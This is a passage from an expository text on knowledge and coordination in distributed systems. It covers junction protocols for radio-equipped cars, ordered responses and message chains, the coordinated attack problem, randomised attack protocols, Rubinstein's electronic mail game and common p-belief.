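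Suppose both cars want to go straight and reach the front in time for an even round. The southbound car goes, because no lane ranks ahead of its own. The eastbound car waits and goes in the next round, when it has priority.

The outcome in the even round can change if the southbound car is turning or absent. Each car at the front broadcasts its lane and its intended exit, if it has a radio. The eastbound car then acts as follows:

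| Southbound lane | No radios | Radios that never fail | Radios that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car going straight on | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Car turning right | Wait | Go | Go if the broadcast arrives |
| No car | Wait | Go | Wait |

Without radios, the eastbound car has the same local state in all three cases. Since it must wait in the first, it must also wait in the others, so the cars take turns as they would at a traffic light.

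With perfect radios, the eastbound car can infer from silence that the other lane is empty. If transmitters can fail, a silent car might be about to cross, so the eastbound car must wait. It can therefore cross sooner when it hears from a turning car than when the other road is empty. In this junction the wait lasts only one round, because the eastbound lane then has priority. The southbound car could cross safely in the even round whether or not anyone heard it, so a lost broadcast causes a delay but can't cause a collision.

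Alpturer and colleagues consider transmitters that fail permanently and ones that lose individual broadcasts. They treat older vehicles without radios in essentially the same way. They assume that no vehicle breaks down and blocks its lane, and they leave for later work the case of drivers who break the protocol to cross sooner.

### What counts as an optimal protocol

The eastbound car's wait at an empty junction is unnecessary because it could have gone without a collision. A protocol can include unnecessary waiting and still be optimal, in the sense that no other protocol gets every vehicle across at least as early in every run and some vehicle across earlier. This can happen even if every vehicle broadcasts everything it knows and no radio fails. A protocol without unnecessary waiting is always optimal in this sense.

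Alpturer and colleagues show this with a lone car that waits at an intersection for two rounds for no reason. Two more cars then arrive, whose moves conflict with each other but not with the first car's. The protocol sends one of them first if the lone car is waiting when they arrive, and the other first if nobody is there. If the lone car had left at once, the newcomers couldn't tell whether it had ever been there, so they would have to cross in the same order in both cases. One of them would then cross later in one case than under the original protocol, so speeding up the first car can't improve the protocol for everyone.

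They therefore prefer a measure called lexicographic optimality. It compares two protocols, given the same arrivals and failures, by the first round in which they send different sets of vehicles. One protocol is better if, whenever the two differ, it sends all the vehicles the other sends in that round and at least one more. A protocol is lexicographically optimal if no other protocol is better. With full broadcasts and no failures, such a protocol causes no unnecessary waiting.

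If every vehicle knows the time, the priority order and which moves the policy permits, the second program has exactly one implementation, and it is safe and lexicographically optimal. What is optimal depends on the information the vehicles exchange. At our junction, for example, taking turns is optimal for cars without radios, but better protocols exist once the cars can broadcast.

### Programs with several implementations, or none

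The priority order also prevents a circularity. Suppose that we replace the second program with "if you know that no conflicting car is going now, go", and that both cars know everything about the junction. Both cars follow the program if the southbound car goes and the eastbound car waits, or the other way round, so the program has two implementations. If both cars must run identical code and nothing in their local states distinguishes them, they must act alike. The program then has no implementation, because if both wait, each knows that the other isn't going and should go, and if both go, neither knows that the other isn't going.

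If the lanes have a priority order, the highest-priority lane decides without reference to the others. Each lower lane then decides in turn, using a test that refers only to decisions already made.

*Knowledge-based programs* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, 1997) gives a condition under which a knowledge-based program corresponds to exactly one system, and shows how hard it is to determine whether a program has exactly one implementation, or any at all. A common way to ensure a unique implementation is to give every agent a clock. *Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2026) applies this to a track robot that the environment moves by zero or one unit per step. The clock limits how far the robot can have gone, though it no longer gives the exact position. A robot that reads 4 at time 3 can't be beyond position 3, so it knows that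 it is in the goal and must stop. The rule "stop at exactly 3" therefore no longer implements the program.

*Theory KBPs*, part of the same computer-checked work, contains the general proof. The starting states determine what each agent knows at time 0, and therefore what it does. This determines the possible states at time 1, and so on. Later points can't affect what an agent knows now, because it can use its clock to distinguish them from the present. The argument covers tests about the current state of the world, but not "no conflicting car is going now", which refers to a decision another agent is making at the same moment. The two cars therefore also needed a priority order.

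The implementation also depends on the robot's memory. *Theory Robot* describes two versions that Gammie's algorithm generated for a robot that may start moving again after stopping. If the robot remembers all its readings, it stays put once it knows that it is in the goal. If it has only a clock and its current reading, it may stop at position 2 when it reads 3, then read 2 and no longer know that it is in the goal. It can therefore alternate between stopping and moving, although it always stops at position 4.

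A knowledge-based program can also stop meeting its specification when a designer rules out some starting states. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* discusses Beverly Sanders's objection that these programs therefore lack a certain monotonicity property. An ordinary program still meets its specification after such a change, because the remaining runs were already possible. In a knowledge-based program, the agents may now know more and therefore act differently. Suppose a car's program is "if you do not know that the other road is empty, sound the horn", and the car always sounds its horn because it can't see the other road. If we consider only cases where the other road is empty, the car knows this and never sounds the horn, so the program fails a specification that requires the horn to sound.

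### The cost of testing for knowledge

Even a program with a unique implementation may be hard to turn into code. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes a trial-and-error method in which the designer guesses a concrete test for each knowledge test, uses a model checker to see whether the two always agree, and revises the guess if they don't. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) point out that the designer must still come up with the right guess. They automate this step for agents whose knowledge depends only on what they currently observe. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) gives techniques that can construct an implementation, if one exists, for a single agent with perfect recall. Because finding an exact implementation can be complex, Huang and van der Meyden later proposed a variant of knowledge-based programs that lets the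 designer work with approximations.

An agent could instead evaluate the knowledge tests while it is running. It would then have to track every state consistent with its information, which can take a lot of computation. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) discusses compiling knowledge-based programs into reactive plans, in which each action depends only on what the agent has just sensed. Reactive plans with loops can achieve the same goals, but a knowledge-based program can be exponentially shorter. The designer may therefore have to choose between a short program with slow tests and a much longer one that is easy to run.

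Alpturer and colleagues found a short test for the junction that takes little computation. Each car starts with an empty list of moves and goes through the lanes that rank ahead of its own. If it has heard from the car at the front of a lane, it adds that car's move if it is compatible with those already on the list. If it has heard nothing, it adds every move from that lane that is compatible with the list. The car goes if its own move is compatible with everything on the final list. This gives the same answer as the knowledge test, but the car only has to check the lanes, no matter how many histories could have led to its local state.

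## Acting in a fixed order

At the junction, a car with priority could cross whether or not anyone had heard from it. In many other tasks, an agent may act only once another has acted. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, gives the example of a suspended bank account. In a slightly adapted version, C is a customer, A is the bank's head office, and B holds a cheque from C. Once C deposits enough money at a local branch, A must reactivate the account and B must then cash the cheque. B may cash it at the same moment A reactivates the account, but she pays a fine if she tries any earlier.

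Nobody can predict when C will make the deposit, or whether C will make it at all, so the agents can't rely on a clock alone. If C always made the deposit at 3 p.m., they could agree in advance that A acts at 4 and B at 5, and nobody would have to send a message. Ben-Zvi calls an unpredictable event like the deposit a trigger, and calls the task an ordered response. If the trigger occurs, every agent must respond, and none may respond before the agent ahead of it in the order. If it doesn't occur, nobody may respond.

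### What each agent must know

The deposit is a necessary condition for A's action, so by the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem A must know about the deposit when it acts. B must know that A has acted, and since A acts only if it knows about the deposit, B must also know that A knows about it. If a shop may send C some goods only after B has cashed the cheque, the shop must know that B knows that A knows about the deposit.

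Moses proves the general version. Number the agents 1 to k in the order in which they must act, and let ψ be the fact that the trigger has occurred. Whenever agent j acts, the following must hold:

KⱼKⱼ₋₁…K₁ψ

The theorem has three conditions besides the ordering. Each action must be conscious, as in the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem. Each agent must remember that it has acted. ψ must be a necessary condition for the first action and must stay true once it becomes true.

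The proof is by induction along the order. Once A has acted, it remembers having done so. It could only have acted after the deposit, and the deposit can't be undone, so from then on A knows about the deposit. If B has acted at a given point, it has also acted at every point it can't distinguish from that one. A has therefore acted at all those points too, and by the first step A knows about the deposit at each of them, so B knows that A knows about it. The same argument shows that once the shop has acted, it knows that B knows that A knows about the deposit, and so on along the order.

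Without the memory condition, A could reactivate the account and then return to a local state it might also have had before the deposit. B could still cash the cheque at the right time, but A would no longer know about the deposit, so B couldn't know that A knew. Adding one bit to A's local state to record whether A has acted is enough to prevent this. The third condition holds for "C has made a deposit" but not for "the account is in credit", because C may withdraw the money after A has acted.

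Nested knowledge isn't always enough. Suppose A hears about the deposit but takes two more days to reactivate the account. During those two days, B may already know that A knows about the deposit. If she acts on this knowledge while the account is still suspended, she will pay the fine.

The agents avoid this problem if each one acts as soon as it has the nested knowledge that the theorem requires. B can know only what is true, so when she first knows that A knows about the deposit, A does know about it. A must therefore have acted already or be acting at that moment. This is also the fastest correct solution for a given set of messages and delivery times, because the theorem rules out acting any earlier.

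### Chains of messages

If agents have no clocks and messages can take any amount of time, B must hear from A, directly or through others, before acting. Chandy and Misra proved this in *How Processes Learn* (1986), using an ordering of events that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. In this ordering, one event precedes another if it happens earlier at the same agent, if it is the sending of a message and the other is its receipt, or if a series of such steps, called a chain of messages, connects them.

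Chandy and Misra proved that if A doesn't know a fact at one time, and B knows at a later time that A knows it, then a chain of messages must have led from A to B in between. For news of the deposit, the chain must start at C and pass through A before it reaches B. With more agents, it must pass through all of them in the order they act, though it may also pass through others.

The proof resembles the drawing of dots and lines for the two coins, but each dot is now a whole history of events. One history ends before the deposit, and a longer one ends when B acts. Chandy and Misra show that if no chain ran through C, A and B in that order between these two moments, we can get from the later history back to the earlier one in three steps. The first step joins two histories that B can't tell apart, the second joins two that A can't tell apart, and the third joins two that C can't tell apart.

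C always knows whether it has made the deposit, so if B knows that A knows about it, B also knows that A knows that C knows. By the three steps, C must then know about the deposit in the earlier history. But C hasn't made it yet in that history, so this is impossible, and there must have been a chain.

In an asynchronous network, B therefore can't cash the cheque on the basis of C's message alone, however long she waits, because C's message to A may still be on its way. Ben-Zvi shows that even agents who share a clock need the full chain if there is no limit on delivery times.

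Chandy and Misra also proved a matching result about how agents lose knowledge. In their example, five agents in a line pass a single token back and forth, starting from the left end. When the middle agent holds the token, it knows that its left neighbour knows that the leftmost agent doesn't hold the token. The left neighbour can lose its knowledge about the leftmost agent only after a chain of messages from the middle agent, so the middle agent can rely on what it knows for as long as it keeps the token.

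Even an ordinary service such as a shared variable can require extensive message chains. A linearizable register is a shared variable that behaves as though each read or write took effect at one instant, in an order consistent with real time. Nataf and Moses prove that any implementation of one in an asynchronous network must create such chains among operations of all types.

### Waiting instead of hearing back

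Time limits on delivery can make a message from A unnecessary. Suppose all the agents share a clock, and C's messages reach A within 3 steps and B within 1. C makes the deposit at time t and immediately sends A and B a message stating t. A reactivates the account as soon as it receives its message.

B hears about the deposit at t + 1, but she can't act yet because the message to A may still be on its way. At t + 3 she knows that A has received it and acted, so she can cash the cheque without hearing from A. She can't do so any earlier, even if A acted at t + 1, because her local state would be the same in a run where the message to A takes the full 3 steps.

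In *Beyond Lamport's happened-before* (2014), Ben-Zvi and Moses identify the communication pattern that ordered actions require in such systems, which they call a centipede. Its body is a chain of messages from the trigger to the last agent. Its legs are guarantees, based on the delivery limits, that messages branching off the body reach the earlier agents in time.

To define it exactly, let a node be an agent at a particular time, such as (B, t + 3). Suppose that the trigger occurs at (C, t), and that agents 1 to k must respond in order, with agent k acting at time t′. A centipede is a sequence of nodes θ₀, θ₁, …, θₖ with these properties:

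- θ₀ is (C, t), and θₖ is agent k at time t′.
- A chain of messages leads from each node to the next. Waiting at one agent counts as part of a chain, and neighbouring nodes may be the same.
- For each h from 1 to k − 1, a message sent from θₕ would reach agent h by t′ even if every delivery took as long as possible.

In the example, θ₀ and θ₁ are both (C, t), and θ₂ is (B, t + 3). The body is C's message to B followed by B's wait. The only leg runs from (C, t) to (A, t + 3).

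Ben-Zvi and Moses prove that every run in which the last agent acts contains a centipede. If B acted in a run without one, we could delay every message outside the chains leading to B for as long as the limits allow. B wouldn't notice any difference, but A wouldn't hear about the deposit in time.

A centipede also gives the agents the knowledge they need if every agent remembers everything and sends its complete history to all its neighbours at each step. The sender at each branching node knows that its news will reach the agent at the end of the leg in time, and passes this guarantee along the body. The branching nodes must come in the right order because the news sent to B must include the guarantee that A will receive the news in time.

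Different links let B act sooner in different ways. The table applies when each extra link takes exactly one step and A acts on the first message it receives.

| Extra link | Where the news branches off to A | When B can act |
|---|---|---|
| None | C at t | t + 3 |
| From A to B | A, when it hears from C; otherwise C at t | One step after A acts, or at t + 3 if that is sooner |
| From B to A | B at t + 1 | t + 2 |

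If there is a link from B to A, B forwards the news as soon as she hears it. She then knows that A will have it by t + 2, so she needs no reply.

The branching node can also be an agent with no part of its own in the task. In Ben-Zvi's version of the bank example, C's message to A can take up to 10 days, so B may have to wait until t + 10 even if the message reaches A after 2 days. A supervisor at the bank hears about the deposit at t + 3 and tells both A and B. The supervisor's message to A takes at most 4 days, so it arrives by t + 7. B receives the supervisor's message at t + 8 and can cash the cheque immediately.

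B may not need to receive news of the deposit. Suppose the supervisor writes to B every day until the news arrives, then stops writing to B and tells A. The supervisor's messages reach B within 5 days, so if the news arrives at t + 2, B can tell by t + 7 that the supervisor didn't write to her at t + 2. A must have heard from the supervisor by t + 6, so B can cash the cheque at t + 7. Ben-Zvi and Moses therefore let the body of a centipede include informative silences as well as messages.

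Adding agents to the order needn't add delay. In the original example, suppose C also sends the shop a dated message that arrives by t + 3. The shop then knows at t + 3 that B knows that A knows about the deposit, so it can send the goods immediately, while B is cashing the cheque. With a chain of messages, the shop would have to wait for word to travel from C to A to B to the shop.

If there is no limit on delivery times, a centipede cannot have legs, so its body must pass through every agent in order, as Chandy and Misra's theorem requires. If every message instead takes a fixed time, B never learns anything useful from early arrivals, because she can use the date of the deposit to calculate when A must have acted.

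Waiting is safe only if the limits hold in every run and A can't fail. If C's message to A took 4 steps, or A crashed before acting, B would cash the cheque too early at t + 3. Nataf and colleagues study ordered responses in networks where some agents can crash. They find that an agent doesn't always need a crash-proof signal from the one before it, because it can learn indirectly that the earlier agent has acted.

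### Minimum gaps and deadlines

The same approach works when the specification requires a minimum gap. If B must act at least 2 steps after A, she can act at t + 5. But a maximum gap can reverse who needs to know about whom. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2012) shows this with a contract. After C makes a deposit, one person must sign the contract and another must deliver goods no more than 5 days after the signing.

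The person delivering the goods can't wait to hear about the signing, because word of it could take a week to arrive, which would be too late. The person signing therefore has to ensure that the deadline is met. She does this by waiting until she knows that the other person will have heard about the deposit and delivered the goods no more than 5 days after she signs. She must know what the other person will know in the future, even though the delivery may come after she signs.

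### Timing without clocks

B needed a clock to wait until t + 3. *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (Dan, Manohar and Moses, 2017) studies agents that have no clocks but know the minimum and maximum delivery times. Its examples include circuits that run without a clock signal, where data takes a limited time to travel along each wire, and biological systems such as the brain.

In such a system, a slow message can act as a timer. Suppose that C's message takes at most 3 steps to reach A and at least 3 to reach B. B can act as soon as she receives hers, because A must have received its own by then. If B must act at least x steps after A, the condition is

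L(C→B) ≥ U(C→A) + x

where L is the minimum delivery time and U the maximum. The limits can also ensure that B acts before A. If B's message takes at most 1 step and A's takes at least 2, B can act on receipt and be sure of acting first. In an asynchronous network, A would have to wait until it heard from B.

B can sometimes get the timing right even if C sends her nothing. Suppose that C sends messages to A and D, while another agent, E, sends messages to D and B. The delivery times are as follows:

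| Message | Minimum steps | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|
| C to A | 1 | 6 |
| C to D | 2 | 4 |
| E to D | 1 | 2 |
| E to B | 6 | 8 |

Suppose D hears from C before it hears from E. C's message takes at least 2 steps to reach D and E's takes at most 2, so E must have sent its messages after C did. E's message takes at least 6 steps to reach B, while C's takes at most 6 to reach A. B therefore receives E's message after A has acted.

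Dan and colleagues call this pattern a zigzag, because the argument runs forward in time along some messages and backward along others. They prove that B can meet this kind of requirement only if a suitable zigzag exists, though it may have many more turns than this one.

The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem implies that B must also know that the zigzag exists. When she receives E's message, she can't tell whether C has sent anything yet. She can act once D has also told her that it heard from C before it heard from E. D's report that it has heard from C isn't enough by itself. If D can reach B in one step, that report could arrive as soon as 3 steps after C sent its messages, when A might still have 3 more steps to wait.

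## Two generals who must attack together

When agents act in a fixed order, each needs to know only about those before it, but when they must all act at the same moment, each needs to know about all the others. The standard example of acting simultaneously is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. According to Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, it was the first problem in distributed computing proved unsolvable.

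Two divisions of an army are camped on hills north and south of a valley where the enemy is waiting. They will win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone will lose. When night falls, the two generals, North and South, have no plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The journey takes an hour, and the messenger may get lost or be captured. That night, every messenger happens to get through. How long will it take the generals to arrange an attack?

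Suppose North sends the message "attack at dawn" and South receives it. North doesn't know whether the message has arrived, and South wouldn't attack without it, so North can't attack yet. South sends an acknowledgement. But South doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and North won't attack without it. North must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. However many messages arrive, the sender of the latest one still doesn't know whether it arrived.

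### Removing the last message

Halpern and Moses prove that no deterministic protocol for exchanging messages can avoid this problem.

Suppose a correct protocol leads to an attack in at least one run. Of the runs with an attack, take one in which the fewest messages arrive beforehand. At least one message must arrive, because the generals have no plan to attack without communicating. Suppose the last message to arrive goes from North to South.

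Consider a second run that is the same until just before that message arrives. This time the enemy captures the messenger, and no other messenger gets through before the time of the attack. North receives the same messages in both runs, so its local state is the same and it attacks in the second run too. Since the protocol is correct, South must also attack. But fewer messages arrive in this run than in the first one, which we chose because it had the fewest. The protocol therefore never leads to an attack.

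The generals can't solve the problem however rarely messengers fail, because the specification doesn't allow a lone attack in any run. Guaranteed delivery doesn't help if it can take arbitrarily long, because the last message could still be on its way at dawn. Halpern and Moses also show that, even if the attacks needn't be simultaneous, no protocol that uses unreliable messengers and ever leads to an attack can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

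### Why acting together requires common knowledge

Halpern and Moses use levels of knowledge to explain what the generals lack. When the first message arrives, South knows that North wants to attack. When the acknowledgement arrives, North knows that South knows this. Each delivery adds at most one level, and the generals can reach any finite level if enough messengers get through. Although k levels were enough for k muddy children, no finite number is enough for the generals, because they need common knowledge that they are attacking.

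To see why, we can draw the system as dots and lines again and suppose that both generals attack at one dot. If a line labelled "North" connects that dot to another, North has the same local state at both, so North attacks at the second dot too. South must also attack there, because the protocol is correct. The same is true of lines labelled "South", with the generals' roles swapped. However many lines we follow, we reach only dots where both generals attack, so the attack is common knowledge.

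With unreliable messengers, however, we can always follow lines to a run in which no message has arrived. Each step removes the last delivery, and the general who sent that message can't tell the difference. Nobody attacks in the run without deliveries, so the attack can't be common knowledge. More generally, Halpern and Moses prove that a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge then had no message been delivered. Generals who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they can't make an order common knowledge by sending messengers.

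Moses extends this to every condition that must hold when agents act together. A set of actions is necessarily simultaneous if no agent performs its action unless all the others are performing theirs at the same moment. The theorem is that if such actions are all conscious, and ψ is a necessary condition for any one of them, then common knowledge of ψ is a necessary condition for all of them. For example, if North may attack only when a bridge is intact, both generals need common knowledge that it is intact, even if South's troops never go near it.

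The proof applies the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem repeatedly. South attacks only if North does, so the bridge being intact is a necessary condition for South's attack as well. By the theorem, each general must know that the bridge is intact when attacking. Since they attack only together, each general's knowledge is also a necessary condition for the other's attack. Each must therefore know that the other knows, and each further application of the theorem adds another level. The nesting never ends, because simultaneous actions have no first agent. When actions are ordered, it ends with the first agent, who doesn't need to know about anyone else's action.

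### When agents can fire together

Some groups can meet this requirement. In Moses's simple version of the firing squad problem, no member malfunctions, and any member may receive a "go" message from outside. All the members must then fire at the same moment, and none may fire unless a go message has arrived. Firing might represent updating every copy of a database at once, or making an announcement at several sites. By the theorem, the members can fire only when they have common knowledge that a go message has arrived.

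Common knowledge is also sufficient here. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is, so they all gain common knowledge of it at the same moment. If each member fires as soon as it is common knowledge that a go message has arrived, they all fire together. No correct protocol could make them fire earlier with the same exchange of messages.

Suppose the members share a clock and every message arrives within 3 steps. A member that receives the go message at time t immediately sends all the others a message stating t. At t + 3 everyone has the news, and everyone knows that everyone has it, so they can all fire. In the bank example, B could cash the cheque sooner if A told her the account was active, but early deliveries and replies don't let the firing squad fire sooner. Until t + 3, every message sent since the go message could still be on its way, so the argument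 about removing the last message applies.

Whether a message is timestamped also matters. Halpern and Moses describe two robots, R2 and D2, with a link that delivers messages either immediately or after a fixed delay, say one second. R2 sends a message without a timestamp. After one second, R2 knows that D2 has it. But D2 can't tell whether the message arrived immediately, so it must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it has arrived. The message may have taken a second to arrive, so R2 must wait two seconds in total before it knows that D2 is sure. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, so it never becomes common knowledge that R2 sent the message.

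If the message always took exactly one second to arrive, then one second after R2 sent it, the robots would have common knowledge that it had been sent. The same would happen if the robots shared a clock and the message stated when it was sent. The robots' problem is therefore uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself.

Real systems always have some uncertainty about exactly when each processor starts and how long each message takes. Halpern and Moses prove that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in such systems. The result applies to people too, since the muddy children may take slightly different amounts of time to understand what their father says.

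Yet people and computers coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that most tasks don't require absolute simultaneity, and that weaker forms of common knowledge are enough for many of them. A simplified model in which common knowledge arises can also be accurate enough to guide action in a real system. For example, the sites of a distributed database may record a transaction at slightly different times. Any brief inconsistency between their records matters only if a site has to act on them during that time.

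### Attacking by a secret number

The generals can do better if they accept some risk of a lone attack. When they know how often messengers fail, North can send the order several times and attack regardless, as Alice did with Bob. Each extra messenger makes a lone attack less likely.

This plan fails if the enemy can choose which messengers to capture, because it can capture them all. The algorithm by Varghese and Lynch limits the risk even then. A general starts with 1 if ready and chooses 1 to attack. The generals must therefore hold back if either is unready, and attack if both are ready and every message arrives. North draws a random number k from 1 to R, and both generals send everything they know in each of the R rounds. The enemy can't read the messages, so its choice of which to capture can't depend on k.

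Each general counts levels of knowledge from 0. A general who hears that the other has reached level l moves up to level l + 1, unless he is already at that level or higher. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that this count matches the levels of "everyone knows" exactly. After the last round, a general at level k or higher attacks if both generals are ready.

A general reaches level l only after hearing that the other has reached level l − 1, so their final levels differ by at most one. With R = 10 and both generals ready, the probabilities are as follows.

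| Messages that arrive | North's level | South's level | Both attack | Only South attacks | Neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All except South's last | 9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All in rounds 1 to 6, then only North's in round 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All in rounds 1 to 6, then none | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only North's first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

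In the third row, both generals attack if k is 6 or less, and neither does if k is 8 or more. South attacks alone only if k is 7. The chance of a lone attack is at most one in ten, wherever the enemy chooses to stop the exchange.

With ten rounds, the earlier lower bound of 1/(R + 1) left open whether a better algorithm could reduce this risk to 1/11, or about 9.1%. In June 2026, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum ruled this out by proving a lower bound of 1/R.

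To prove the new bound, suppose that a protocol keeps the probability of disagreement at or below ε, whatever the enemy does. Then, for any given set of captures, the generals' probabilities of attacking can differ by at most ε. If no messages arrive, neither general can rule out that the other is unready, so each attacks with probability 0.

We can now add the first round's messages one at a time. If only North's message arrives, North can't tell that it did, so North still attacks with probability 0 and South attacks with probability at most ε. If South's message also arrives, South can't tell that it did, so South's limit is still ε. Adding the messages in the opposite order gives the same limit for North. By the same reasoning, each further round raises the limit by at most ε, so after R complete rounds each general attacks with probability at most Rε. But they must attack with probability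 1 if all the messages arrive, so ε must be at least 1/R. If the generals limited the risk to 5% with ten rounds, each would attack with probability at most 0.5 even if every messenger got through.

A lower risk might be possible if at least one of the two messages is certain to arrive in each round. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's lower bound for this case is a constant times 3⁻ᴿ. Varghese and Lynch's algorithm still works, but it may no longer be the best.

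### The electronic mail game

In the randomised problem, the specification determines how much risk is acceptable. In game theory, the generals weigh the risk of a lone attack against the possible gain from a joint one. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 shows that even very many confirmations may not persuade them to attack. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) analyses a variant of the game, which we can retell with North and South.

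The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong. A general who waits gets 0. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is weak and the other general attacks too, and −2 otherwise. Only North learns whether the enemy is weak. If it is, North's computer automatically sends a message to South's, and each computer replies to every message it receives. Each message gets lost with probability 0.1, so the exchange eventually stops. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

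After a long exchange, both know that the enemy is weak, both know that both know it, and so on for many levels. But if the generals are rational, and it is common knowledge that they are, they never attack. We can see this by starting with the lowest numbers of messages:

- **North has sent none.** The enemy must be strong, so North waits.
- **South has sent none.** Either the enemy is strong, or it is weak and North's first message got lost. The probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11. North waits if the enemy is strong, so an attack is worth at most 1/11 − 2 × 10/11 = −19/11 to South, who therefore waits.
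- **North has sent one.** Either this message got lost, or it arrived and the reply got lost. The probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. If the message got lost, South has sent none and waits. An attack is therefore worth at most 9/19 − 2 × 10/19 = −11/19 to North, who waits.
- **South has sent one.** Either this message got lost, in which case North has sent only one and waits, or North's second message got lost. The probabilities are again 10/19 and 9/19, so South waits.

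The same reasoning applies to every higher number. A general's latest message is more likely to have got lost than the reply to it, because the reply can get lost only if the message arrived. Each general therefore believes that the other probably hasn't received the latest message and will wait in that case. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other attacks with a probability of more than 2/3, but this probability stays below 1/2 however rarely messages get lost, so a more reliable network doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein’s Proof* goes through the same steps for a version in which the two situations have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

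The generals would do better with fewer messages. Suppose the computers stop after North's first message. If South attacks when it receives the message, North expects South to attack with probability 0.9, so attacking is worth 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 to North. South then knows that the enemy is weak and that North is attacking, so South should attack too.

With automatic replies, the generals could still agree that North will attack whenever the enemy is weak, and South whenever at least one message arrives. Against a weak enemy, this rule would still be worth 0.7 to North on average. But if no reply came, North would now do better to wait. South would expect this and have no reason to attack after sending only one reply, and the same reasoning would then rule out attacking after any larger number of messages. A designer who programs both computers to launch the attack can impose the rule, but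 generals who decide for themselves can't rely on each other to follow it.

### How sure the generals must be

In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a weaker form of common knowledge that explains this difference. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does too, and so on.

With a single message and no replies, North assigns a probability of 0.9 to the message having arrived. If it has arrived, South is certain that it has. So whenever the message arrives, both generals believe with probability at least 0.9 that it did. They also know that the message is sent only if the enemy is weak. Each therefore believes with probability at least 0.9 that the enemy is weak, that the other believes this with probability at least 0.9, and so on at every level, which makes the enemy's weakness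 common 0.9-belief.

With unlimited replies, North may assign a probability of only 9/19, or about 0.47, to South having received anything. For any p above this, the reasoning that ruled out the attack also applies to the levels of belief, with each level ruling out one more number of messages. The enemy's weakness is therefore never common p-belief for p above 9/19.

Whether this matters depends on the payoffs. Suppose a joint attack on a weak enemy is worth g to each general, and any other attack costs c. A general who expects the other to attack a weak enemy with probability p should attack too if pg is greater than (1 − p)c, or

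p > c / (g + c)

If the enemy's weakness is common p-belief for a p above this threshold, the generals can follow a rule for attacking that neither would gain by abandoning alone. The results below are for g = 1 and messages that get lost with probability 0.1.

| Cost of a failed attack | Required probability | One message, no reply | Unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | Can coordinate | Can coordinate |
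| 2 | 2/3 | Can coordinate | Cannot coordinate |
| 20 | 20/21 | Cannot coordinate | Cannot coordinate |

In the last row, the required probability is about 0.952. A reply would not help North reach it, but North could do so by sending two copies of the message without replies, because the probability that at least one arrives is 0.99.

Common p-belief makes an attack possible but doesn't guarantee one. If each general expects the other to wait, both should wait, even when the enemy's weakness is common knowledge. Common p-belief also doesn't rule out an attack by one general alone. With a single message, North attacks alone in a tenth of the cases where the enemy is weak. As the losses from a failed attack grow, the required probability approaches 1, and the problem becomes more like the original one, in which no risk is acceptable.

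### Generals who may not be rational

The textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* describes common knowledge as a prerequisite for everyday coordination and agreement. Lederman argues that neither coordinated attack nor the electronic mail game supports this. It would seem bizarre if one general sent seventeen messages during the night, each promising to attack, and both generals then stayed in their camps. In experiments on similar games, many people do coordinate after a few messages. Lederman argues that the models give the wrong answer because they assume the generals' rationality is common knowledge.

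Lederman restates the coordinated attack result in terms of belief, assuming that a rational general attacks only if they believe the other will. Suppose that both generals are rational, that each general who attacks believes that they are doing so, and that the generals have common belief in all of this. Then they attack only if they have common belief that they are both attacking. But Lederman proves that this no longer follows if they have only a finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality, however large the number. For example, each general may think that the other could be a fanatic who would attack regardless of the danger. Or each may think that the other suspects them of being a fanatic, or that the other suspects them of having this suspicion.

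In the electronic mail game, a rational general can also attack if the other general is likely enough to be reckless. In a numerical example from Lederman, South believes with probability 0.6 that North is reckless and would attack whenever the enemy is weak. If North is not reckless, North attacks only after sending at least two messages. If South has sent one message, the probability that North will attack is 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or about 0.79. This is above 2/3, so a rational South attacks.

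North may not be reckless, but may think there is a 60% chance that South has this suspicion. If South attacks after sending two messages when it doesn't have the suspicion, North should also attack after sending two, since the probability is again about 0.79. If South doesn't have the suspicion and is certain that North attacks after two, South should do the same. Both generals are then rational and certain that the other is rational. But North isn't certain that South is certain of North's rationality, so their rationality isn't common knowledge.

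Lederman uses common knowledge of rationality as an example of an assumption that could be false, but leaves open which of the common-knowledge assumptions is false. Rejecting this one is plausible in itself, because people can choose sensibly without being certain that everyone else does, just as they can without being certain of the laws of physics.

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, Thomason (2021) defends common belief against this objection. An action can make sense to an observer without being rational, since wishful thinking or carelessness can also explain it. Thomason also argues that people can form common beliefs without checking each level separately, because they assume that others share what they themselves take for granted unless something suggests otherwise.

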